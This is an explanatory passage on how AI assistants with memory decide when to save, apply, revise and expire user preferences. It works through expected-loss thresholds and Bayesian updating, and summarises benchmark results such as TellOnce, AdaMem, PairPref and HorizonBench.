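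The assistant can hold a remark and still act on it, as with (d). The user has said how long the statement applies, so the assistant can leave coffee out of Thursday's breakfast and delete the note on Monday. Remarks (a), (c) and (f) have no end date, so the assistant needs some way to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz worked out when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Outlook email. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, to estimate the probability that a user opening a message would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user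 to check.

Horvitz begins with four possible outcomes, since the program can act or wait, and the user may or may not want the action. Each outcome has a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are

EU(act) = *p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = *p* · *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(wait, unwanted)

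Acting becomes more attractive as *p* rises. At some threshold the two values are equal, and above it the program should act.

The assistant can also ask before acting. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action would, but it is usually worse than just acting if they do want the action. Asking is therefore often the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is neither high nor low. This gives two probability thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting.

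The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't find an exact time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing an hour. The same principle suggests that after remark (a), an assistant should save "wants short replies to yes-or-no questions" rather than "wants short answers", because the narrower note is more likely to be right and does less damage if wrong.

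LookOut's mistakes were easy to see because an unwanted appointment appeared on the screen. It is harder to notice when an assistant wrongly saves a remark as a lasting preference, so a rule for memory should treat that mistake as more serious.

### A rule for saving

The calculation for the life-support cases compared acting on a remark with ignoring it. Horvitz's method adds the option of asking, and it gives a simple rule for memory if a correct decision costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the user has a wish that lasts, *W* the cost of a false save, *M* the cost of a missed preference and *A* the cost of asking. The average costs are then

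- (1 − *p*)*W* for saving
- *pM* for letting the remark pass
- *A* for asking, assuming the user gives an accurate answer

The assistant should choose the option with the lowest expected loss: *pM* for letting the remark pass, *A* for asking, or (1 − *p*)*W* for saving. Letting the remark pass is better than asking when *p* < *A*/*M*, and saving is better than asking when *p* > 1 − *A*/*W*.

In an invented example, a false save has a penalty of 6, a missed preference has a penalty of 2 and a question has a penalty of 0.5. The assistant should let the remark pass if *p* is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and about 0.92, and save if it is higher. The table applies these penalties to two probabilities from earlier examples and one for a clear instruction.

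| Remark | *p* | Cost of saving | Cost of letting it pass | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c), if 11% have a lasting aversion | 0.11 | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.50 | Let it pass |
| (a), if 60% want shorter answers in general | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Ask |
| (b), if 95% mean it to last | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.90 | 0.50 | Save |

If the penalty for asking is 2 instead, asking is never worthwhile. The assistant then chooses between saving and letting the remark pass using the threshold from the life-support cases, *p* = *W*/(*W* + *M*), which is 0.75 here. At that threshold, both options have an average penalty of 1.5. At any other probability, the better option has a lower average penalty. In general, asking can only be worthwhile if *A* is less than *WM*/(*W* + *M*).

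The three policies roughly reflect different views of how bad these outcomes are. Suppose that users who make an explicit request mean it 95% of the time, and that an assistant that never asks questions saves only preferences at least that certain. With *M* = 2, this makes sense if a false save is rated at about 38, or 19 times as bad as a missed preference. An assistant that saves anything more likely than not to last treats the two errors as equally bad. Neither view seems right for every kind of preference, because some false saves do far more harm than others.

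A single remark can therefore justify saving one note but not another. Suppose that after remark (a), the probability that the user wants short answers in general is 0.4, and the probability that they want short replies to yes-or-no questions is 0.8. The narrower note affects fewer answers, so suppose the loss is only 2 for a false save and 1 for a missed preference. Saving the narrow note then has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for letting the remark pass and 0.5 for asking, so the assistant should save it. It should not save the broad note, which would have an expected loss of 3.6.

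The rule's weak point is that nobody has measured *W*, *M* or *A* for an assistant's memory, and they surely differ between users. But the rule is useful even without exact values. It shows, for instance, that making mistakes easier to correct lowers the probability needed for saving. It also shows that a company can't justify saving everything by pointing out that users dislike repeating themselves, because that only makes *M* larger.

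### When the user complains again

The assistant should update the probability as evidence arrives. Suppose 20% of people who type remark (a) have a lasting wish for shorter answers, a more cautious figure than the 60% in the table. The odds of such a wish are *p*/(1 − *p*), or 0.25. If people with the wish are three times as likely as others to complain on any later occasion, each independent complaint triples the odds.

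| Complaints so far | Odds | *p* | Best choice if asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Let it pass |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.43 | Ask |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.69 | Ask |
| 4 | 6.75 | 0.87 | Ask |
| 5 | 20.25 | 0.95 | Save |

An assistant that asks after the second complaint will normally get its answer then, so it won't need to wait for the fifth. If the penalty for asking is 2, the assistant should let three complaints pass and save the preference after the fourth.

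The assistant shouldn't triple the odds for each complaint in one bad session, because someone who is already annoyed is likely to complain again whether or not they have the wish. If 80% of people with the wish would complain a second time that afternoon, and so would 70% of people without it, the second complaint multiplies the odds by only 1.14. The probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and the assistant should still let the remark pass. Counting three such complaints as independent would put the probability at 0.69.

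Complaints made on different days can also share a cause. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI notice of 29 October that GPT-6 would give more concise responses to people using ChatGPT on its free and cheapest paid plans. Three complaints about length in September may all have been reactions to the longer answers ChatGPT gave then. A complaint in November, after the change, would be better evidence of what the user prefers.

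A lack of complaint is also weak evidence that the user doesn't have the wish. If 30% of people with the wish complain about any given long answer, and 10% of the others do, then a long answer that draws no complaint multiplies the odds that the user has the wish by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Three such answers in a row would lower the probability for a user who had complained twice from 0.43 to 0.26. This again assumes that the three silences are independent, which they aren't if the user has given up complaining.

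The rule also assumed that users answer accurately. Someone who has just typed "Ugh" may agree to save a preference they wouldn't want when calm. Suppose a fifth of the people without a lasting wish would say yes out of irritation. After the second complaint, asking would then have an expected loss of about 1.19 (the original 0.5 plus the expected loss from these new false saves), compared with 0.86 for letting the remark pass. It would be better to shorten the answer now and ask on a calmer day.

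### Learning from corrections

To do all this, an assistant must be able to tell when it doesn't know what a user means. The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and change software for a user and receive many corrections. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a correction into a lasting rule only when both its meaning and its scope are clear.

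TellOnce first checks each message for possible reusable corrections. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to. It must support any proposed rule with the user's exact words, and then it compares the rule with those it already has, so that a new correction can revise an old rule instead of contradicting it. If the meaning is still unclear, the system searches the session for up to five relevant passages and tries once more, saving nothing if that also fails.

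TellOnce doesn't keep "For this refactor only, add no dependencies", because it is a temporary instruction about one piece of restructuring. It saves "In this project, do not add new dependencies" as a project rule the first time the user says it. Similarly, if a user who has asked for concise answers says "be detailed this time", the old rule stays in place, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.

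Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions that were new to the system. They took 24 kinds of behaviour from real correction logs and worded each in eight ways.

| Kind of instruction | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applies only to the current task | 48 | Rejected all 48 |
| Should last, but unclear when it applies | 24 | Deferred all 24 |
| Should last, and clear | 120 | Saved 113 |

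The system made no false saves and missed seven preferences. It was less accurate about details. Two automatic judges agreed that its rule preserved the behaviour, scope and conditions in 105 of the 120 lasting cases. Results also depended on the model. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Luna deferred all 24 unclear instructions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 deferred 18.

These are good results for remarks like (b). They are weaker evidence about (a), (c) and (e), because Zhou and colleagues varied how long an instruction should last, where it applied and how clear it was, but not whether the speaker was serious. All the items were also instructions, so a system could sort every one correctly and still mishandle a complaint like "I hate long answers."

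Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the rules changed what agents did. Three simulated users first corrected the agents on practice tasks. The researchers froze the rules, gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections, and counted how often an agent violated at least one of the user's preferences.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Best rival memory system | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
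| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel planning | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel planning | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel planning | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every case, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Part of the improvement came from checks that TellOnce runs while the agent works, rather than from better saving. These checks can make the agent revise an answer before the user sees it.

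The users were language models with fixed lists of preferences. Zhou and colleagues compared such a simulation with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The simulation was good at predicting when a person would correct the agent, but its corrections reflected the same preference as the person's only about two-thirds of the time. Real users are probably harder for agents to learn from.

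### A question or a notice?

TellOnce kept unclear instructions out of its rules but didn't ask users about them. The test therefore shows that some models can recognise an unclear instruction, but not that they would ask a good question about it or that people would welcome the question.

Horvitz found that LookOut's users preferred to spend some time on a message before accepting help, and that this time increased with the length of the message, up to a point. If a user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and withdrew. It waited longer for a reply when it calculated that the user was likely to want help. Horvitz reported no trial of how much the questions annoyed or helped people. The studies of memory offer only scattered comments on this. In Guo and colleagues' study, for example, one user of an AI companion wanted to give permission before each use of a memory, which other users would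 presumably find exhausting.

The assistant should also word its question so that the answer shows how long the preference lasts and which tasks it covers, as in "Should I keep all my answers short in future, or just answers to simple questions like this one?" Asking "Shall I remember that you hate long answers?" encourages the user to say yes but leaves the scope unclear. The assistant should ask its question after giving the short answer about rice, because the user wanted that first.

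Instead of asking, the assistant can save the note and show a notice that lets the user undo it. This usually interrupts less than a question because the user doesn't have to reply. The main difference is that the note stays saved if the user ignores the notice, but nothing is saved if they ignore a question.

Whether saving with a notice is better than asking therefore depends on how many people read the notice. Suppose the notice itself has a loss of 0.1 and half of the users with a false save see the notice and undo the save. The average loss from saving with a notice is then 0.1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5*W*. With *W* = 6, this is 1.02 after the third independent complaint, about twice the loss from asking. After the fourth it is 0.49, slightly less than the loss from asking. If nine users in ten would undo a false save, saving with a notice would have a lower average loss than asking even after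 the second complaint.

These figures hold only if people can tell from the notice what will change. "Memory updated" wouldn't be enough, but "I'll keep answers to yes-or-no questions short from now on" would be much clearer, and it follows Mozilla's advice that a button should describe its effect. A notice also suits remark (b), where the assistant is nearly certain the wish should last but may have misjudged its scope. The user from the earlier example can then say that recipes for the relative in Ohio should stay in cups.

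### Teaching an assistant what to remember

People also differ in what they want an assistant to remember, so a company could let the assistant learn this from each user. In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave a memory system a short written policy about what to save, which the system revised every week in response to feedback. The policy could differ between the people in a user's life, so that the system might save a manager's final decisions but a partner's emotional reactions, if that was what the user wanted.

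The main test used five invented stories, each covering ten weeks of conversations with six recurring people. Every week the system answered ten questions about what it should have remembered, and the user corrected its mistakes. Across two models and two kinds of feedback, AdaMem answered 84.35% of questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for Mem0, a widely used memory system without such a policy. AdaMem also stored 9.27% fewer notes. When the researchers stored only the facts each user wanted, accuracy was about 96%, so better selection could still improve the results considerably.

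The system learned the user's preferences more accurately from explicit feedback than from implicit feedback. Under explicit feedback, the user gave the right answer and said what kind of information the system should remember. Under implicit feedback, the user gave only the right answer, and the system had to infer what kind of information to remember. By the tenth week, a separate model rated the agreement between the learned policy and the user's real preference at 95.0% with explicit feedback and 63.3% with implicit feedback. Of the substantial changes the system made after implicit feedback, 46.1% moved the policy further from what the user wanted and 37.1% moved it closer.

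Even a good policy did little to keep unwanted information out, because the system mostly learned the right rule but then failed to follow it. With explicit feedback, it retained 93.6% of the facts that the user wanted but rejected only 20.1% of the planned distractors, which were related facts that it should have left out. Mem0, which had no policy, rejected 10.9%.

A larger test with 20 new stories found a smaller benefit. With one automatic judge, AdaMem's advantage over Mem0 was 1.45 percentage points, which could be chance. With a second judge, it was 1.55 points, with a range that just excluded zero. AdaMem did better in 12 of the 20 stories with one judge and 11 with the other. The stories were synthetic, and the policies concerned which facts to keep, not how the user wanted the assistant to answer.

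The result still suggests that the simplest remedy for false saves, telling the model not to make them, may not work. A user could say "Don't remember things I say when I'm annoyed", and the model might restate the rule perfectly but still save most of the complaints. A company would have to inspect the saved notes to find out. It could also have a separate step reject any note that the user's own words don't support, as TellOnce does. That would catch invented traits, but not an accurate quotation of something the user said in anger.

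### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which argues that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part called "consider context carefully" explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

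*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, describes several of the Model Spec's rules. A model shouldn't treat a request made in one particular context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. It shouldn't use information merely because it is available, and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date or misunderstood. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

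The rule about single requests is consistent with reading remark (a) as a request for a shorter answer now. It doesn't settle whether the remark also reveals a general dislike, since the user made a general statement as well as a request. It helps even less with (e), where the user says the request should last but is joking.

Under the Spec, the model should state its assumption or ask, instead of silently deciding, when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In KIberblick's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This fits the decision rule, because asking is best over a wider range of probabilities when a wrong action would do more harm. Some of this advice was already in the version of the Spec from October of the previous year, in which OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's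 intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

Memory can also change an assistant's behaviour in ways the user never mentioned. Under the April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), contextual cues or the user's history could override a model's weakest defaults, called guidelines, without an explicit instruction. For example, asking for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that guidelines still work this way. If an assistant wrongly saved remark (e), a later answer about tax might therefore include swearing as well as pirate talk.

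Mowshowitz also quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, if someone angrily demands short answers, the assistant can mention that they usually ask for detail, but it should still give them the short answer.

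Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This may be true of one example that KIberblick describes, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. An example in which a user complained twice about length and then asked for an explanation of a mortgage would be more instructive. The Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use don't fully follow it yet.

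Anthropic takes a less rule-based approach. In the version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals. In the system prompts it published for its late-2025 models, Anthropic told Claude to try to answer an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question at a time. For remark (a), that means telling the user that rice contains no gluten before asking about the length of future answers.

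## How should a saved preference be applied, revised and dropped?

An assistant can save a preference the user really has and still misuse it. If the note leaves out what prompted the remark, the assistant may apply the preference to tasks the user never had in mind, and may keep doing so long after the user's wishes have changed.

### A more informative note

An assistant would probably record remark (a), "Ugh, I hate long answers", as "Prefers short answers". A better note would record where the preference came from and how far it extends.

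| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's words | "Ugh, I hate long answers" |
| Date | 9 November 2026 |
| Trigger | A 900-word reply to a yes-or-no question about rice |
| Preference | Short replies |
| Scope | Yes-or-no questions; unknown for explanations and advice |
| Confidence | Fairly high within that scope, low for answers in general |

The scope would stop the assistant from cutting short the mortgage explanation three weeks later. The date would show whether the complaint came before or after OpenAI made many of ChatGPT's answers more concise at the end of October. If the assistant has misread the remark, someone could find the mistake by checking the quotation and the trigger, which a note saying only "Prefers short answers" would lack.

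Keeping the quotation also keeps a record of the user's irritation, which some people would rather the assistant forgot. The model that writes the answers needs only the preference, the scope and the confidence, so the system can hold back the other fields, including the quotation, until it has to revise the note.

### One preference, two situations

Even with a good note, a model has to judge whether the preference suits the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the assistant should follow the preference in only one. In one pair, the saved note says the user drinks only single-origin coffee brewed by hand, and the user asks what to order at a market stall. The user's wristband has enough credit for any coffee in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the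 other.

Eight models received a list of 16 saved notes that included the preference. In one test they chose among four ready-made replies, and in another they wrote their own. The table gives percentages of pairs.

| Model | Chose a suitable reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both | Followed the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
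| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most models could often pick the right reply but seldom wrote one themselves. For example, when the wristband had little credit, Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the ordinary coffee, but the answer it wrote began "Skip the urn" and suggested going to another shop later.

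Some of the failures are debatable, since someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome that advice. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which a written answer hedged, as in "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company", although a user might find such an answer helpful. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the gap between choosing and writing is only approximate. But the models followed the preference in both written answers in at least 71% of pairs, too often for a few debatable cases to explain.

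Filtering notes by topic would not solve this problem. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. For example, a taste in coffee is relevant to a coffee order regardless of how much credit the user has. Cutting the list from 16 notes to five made no consistent difference either.

A stricter prompt, with a warning that a preference can be true without applying to the current request, raised from 17.9% to 26.8% the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra wrote two suitable answers. But in the multiple-choice test, it made seven of the eight models less likely to follow the preference when they should have.

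Lu and colleagues suggest that the ready-made replies may help because they remind the model that it can set the preference aside. If so, an assistant could draft one answer with the saved preference and one without it, then choose between them. This is untested, but a related method worked in Cahyono's experiment, where the model listed the essential points before receiving any information about the user's tastes. In one setting, the share of cases in which DeepSeek made a personal choice for the user without explaining the trade-off fell from 60% to 15%, and Claude Haiku's share fell from 40% to zero.

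### Irrelevant, repetitive and flattering answers

Many requests have nothing to do with the user's saved preferences. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes such requests, along with questions designed to prompt a model to misuse what it has stored about the user. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages. The 1,700 questions test whether a model brings in irrelevant memories, gives nearly the same answer to different questions, or agrees with the user when the user is wrong.

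Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory, 78 with a system that only retrieved past conversations, and 38 with MemU, which also summarises them into a profile of the user. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing about a user can't bring up their interests where they are irrelevant. But memory doesn't have to make a model more likely to accept false claims in users' questions, and GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting them also fell, from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

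The memory systems returned notes even when none of them resembled the question. The models gave each word of those notes more than twice as much weight as each word of the question. The researchers tried five ways of checking or condensing the notes before the model answered. Some raised the score by up to 20% but reduced the model's recall of things it should remember by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved recall raised the score by at most 6.7%.

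*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models let notes from one part of a user's life affect answers about another, and whether notes about the user's beliefs made the models agree with the user too readily. The median failure rate was 53% on the first test and 98% on the second. In one common type of failure, the model applied the user's characteristics to someone else the user had asked about. An assistant would make that mistake if it wrote a recipe in grams for the user's relative in Ohio because the user prefers metric units.

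These rates don't show how often the problems occur in everyday use. The researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a model as failing if any one of its three answers was bad. Their tests of remedies are more informative because they also measured how often models failed to use a memory that would have helped. One remedy kept only notes close enough in meaning to the question, and another had a separate model choose them.

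| Method | Unrelated notes affect the answer | Too much agreement | Helpful notes not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only notes very similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Notes chosen by another model | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict similarity filter prevented misuse mainly by keeping the models from using saved notes. In tests on five of the models, an optimised prompt gave a better balance between using notes and avoiding misuse. The prompt included instructions to separate directly relevant notes from those that only provide context and those that are irrelevant, and a warning not to treat the user's opinions as facts.

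*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer record of a user's life to test whether an assistant holds back when personalization would be inappropriate, repetitive, outdated or unnecessary. The researchers built 200 artificial users from more than a million real social media actions, such as likes and skipped posts, and gave them chatbot conversations and calendars. Adding a memory system made some models over-personalize more and others less, so a company that changes models can't assume a memory system that worked well with the old one will suit the new one.

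### When the user announces a change

A saved preference may also be out of date. Changes are easiest to notice when the user announces them, as in "I want more detail from now on", but models can still give the old preference if it has changed many times. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models long records in which a value kept changing, such as a meal preference that went from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and asked them for the current value.

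GPT-4o made errors after 64 changes, although it had no trouble with equally long texts without changes. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly after 256 changes. Even newer models did poorly on more complicated records. When given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, though it ran out of space on nine others. Both answered all 40 correctly when the researchers gave them the current state directly.

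In smaller open models, the researchers could usually detect the current value inside the model even when it answered with an old one. The model had kept the information but failed to select it. They explain this with a simplified model of attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text affects the answer. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is the attention score of the current value, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>k</sub>* are the scores of the *k* old ones and *T* is a constant, the probability of choosing the current value is

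*e*<sup>*s<sub>c</sub>*/*T*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s<sub>c</sub>*/*T*</sup> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>)

If a model scores every value equally, the chance that it uses the current one is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of old values still in the text. After three changes of mind about answer length, that chance would be only one in four. Real models do much better because they usually score the latest value higher, but each old value left in the text makes them less likely to use the latest one.

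A memory system should keep a history of what replaced what, but show the answering model only the current preference. The history lets the system restore an old preference if a change turns out to be temporary. Showing the model this history is riskier, even with a clear label. In one test, moving a reminder that a value was "no longer current" closer to the question raised the rate at which the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave old values from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either case. "Wants detailed explanations" is therefore a safer note than "Used to hate long answers but now wants detail".

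Repeating the current value just before the question also raised accuracy, from 41% to 99% for Qwen2.5-14B but only from 42% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. Directly shifting the Llama model's attention towards the current value raised its accuracy to 89%. A company using this method needs software that already tracks which value is current, as well as access to the model's internals.

Many memory tests would miss such errors because they check only whether an answer includes the right information. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that also penalises outdated information:

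score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *A*))

*P* is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, *A* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the outdated facts' share of the total. Suppose an answer should include four current facts and leave out two outdated ones, but it includes three of the current facts and one of the outdated ones. Then *P* is 0.75, *A* is 0.5 and λ is one third, so the score is 0.58 instead of 0.75.

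The researchers applied this score to simulated conversations lasting up to three months, in which users added, changed and withdrew information. Four language models often reused information that was no longer valid, and six memory systems helped only slightly.

### When a life event changes a preference

People don't always say when their preferences change. A user who liked short answers about money may start an accounting course and want full explanations, without telling the assistant. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes. One of its simulated users likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the new preference.

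The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. For each question, a model chooses which of five answers the user would now prefer. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, got 52.8% right, and ten models did worse than random guessing. The scores below chance are less surprising because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, all got wrong without the full history.

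The models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they chose a wrong answer, it was the outdated one 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from evenly spread errors. These differences are consistent but small, so most of the difficulty came from something other than preferences changing.

A follow-up test gives stronger evidence that models miss implied changes. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. People could usually work out the change without that sentence. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators identified the new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

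Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written news article, describes an experiment with nine models and 27,720 test items. The models followed openly stated changes almost perfectly but caught only 2.2% to 13.3% of changes that an event implied, while people caught 93.3%. Some models correctly inferred what the event meant for the user but did not use it in their final choice.

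According to Barlark, presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points and also made models more likely to override preferences that users had explicitly stated. The accuracy gain could explain why results differ so much between tests. The article doesn't name the models or give example questions, so its figures are harder to assess than HorizonBench's.

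Overriding saved preferences too often is a danger because most events don't change people's preferences much. Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5% of 470 events. Starting a new job may have larger effects than many of these plans, and the count leaves out smaller changes. Still, an assistant that rewrote its notes after every piece of news would often replace a correct preference with a guess.

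The assistant would do better to keep the note but treat it as less certain. When the accounting student next asks about depreciation, it can give a fuller answer than usual or ask how much detail they want. It has no reason to change the student's saved preference for metric units.

The assistant should make this adjustment when the user mentions the event. If it waits until the preference next matters, it may not find the right conversation. In HorizonBench, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. For example, a conversation about a new job usually shares few words with a later question about whether it is better to be respected or liked.

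Writing notes as the conversations happen doesn't guarantee success either. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to record any changed preferences and then answer from their notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% using its notes and 27.0% when it read the conversations themselves. Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0% and 58.0%, respectively.

### Expiry dates and fading confidence

An expiry date works well when the user supplies one. "I'm off coffee this week" should stop affecting breakfast suggestions the following Monday, and ChatGPT already rewrites some dated notes in a similar way. For a mood or a complaint, the system has to estimate the date. Users must repeat themselves if the preference expires too early, and they keep getting answers based on a mood or complaint that has passed if it expires too late.

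Confidence could instead fade gradually unless new evidence renews it. If it halves every *h* days, a note that starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> has a confidence after *t* days of

*p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

With a half-life of 90 days, a confidence of 0.8 in remark (a) would fall to 0.4 after three months and 0.2 after six. That seems reasonable for a single complaint. But confidence in a nut allergy mentioned once would also fall from 0.8 to about 0.05 after a year, and a system that deleted every note below 0.1 would lose it.

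An assistant shouldn't delete both notes at the same level of confidence. By the rule from the life-support cases, it needs less certainty to act on a belief when wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly acting on it. If serving nuts to someone with an allergy is a thousand times worse than leaving them out unnecessarily, the assistant should avoid nuts even if the probability of an allergy is only 0.1%. Confidence in the fading note would still drop below that level within two and a half years, so an allergy note shouldn't fade with time. The assistant should remove it only if the user says it is wrong or no longer applies.

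Requiring repetition carries the same risk. When Jiang and colleagues built their artificial users, they counted a preference as lasting only if it had 20 points from explicit actions such as likes (one point each) or 50 points from implicit ones such as lingering on a post (half a point each). Short-term interests needed only three points. These thresholds suit a record of thousands of social media actions, but they would miss an allergy that someone mentions to an assistant only a few times.

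A user may also stop mentioning a preference because the assistant is already following it. Someone who always gets recipes without nuts has no reason to mention the allergy again, and someone who always gets short answers has no long ones to complain about. If the assistant treats this silence as fading interest, it will eventually drop the note and go back to the long answers the user complained about. It should lower its confidence in a note only when the user has had a chance to show a different preference, so a month without conversations should make no difference. A request for more detail after a short answer does count against the note.

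### What a correction should change

Users correct assistants for different reasons, so deleting the note isn't always the right response.

| What the user says | What the assistant should change |
|---|---|
| "That was my mother, not me" | Remove the preference from the user's notes, along with anything inferred from it |
| "I don't mind long answers any more" | End the old preference and check whether related notes still hold |
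| "I only meant yes-or-no questions" | Keep the preference but narrow its scope |
| "Explain this one in full" | Give a full explanation and leave the note alone, unless such requests become common |
| "Please don't bring that up" | Stop mentioning it, and ask whether to delete it if that isn't clear |

When a user corrects a saved note, the system should also reconsider the conclusions it drew from that note. It may have inferred from "Prefers short answers" that the user is impatient, dislikes background information and wants summaries instead of full articles. If the user says "I only meant yes-or-no questions", all three inferences lose support. The system can find them only if it has recorded which note each inference came from. In Sun and colleagues' pilot, no model withdrew an inference in response to the user contradicting it, so models are unlikely to do this without a separate check.

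When a saved preference no longer holds, the system should remove only the related inferences that have no other support, and lower its confidence in the rest. In HorizonBench's simulated users, a change of diet can affect which restaurants a person likes, and through them their plans with friends. But a person who stops being vegetarian may still love a particular vegetarian restaurant.

A deleted note can also come back. If the original conversation remains available, a background process may read "Ugh, I hate long answers" again next week and recreate the note. The system can prevent this by saving the correction as a separate note, such as "Wants full explanations; short replies only to yes-or-no questions". If the user wants the assistant to forget the whole subject, the system shouldn't keep even the correction, so it would have to delete the conversation or exclude it from later processing.

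The assistant should then tell the user what will change. For example, it could say, "I'll keep yes-or-no answers short and explain everything else in full," so the user can object before the next question about mortgages.
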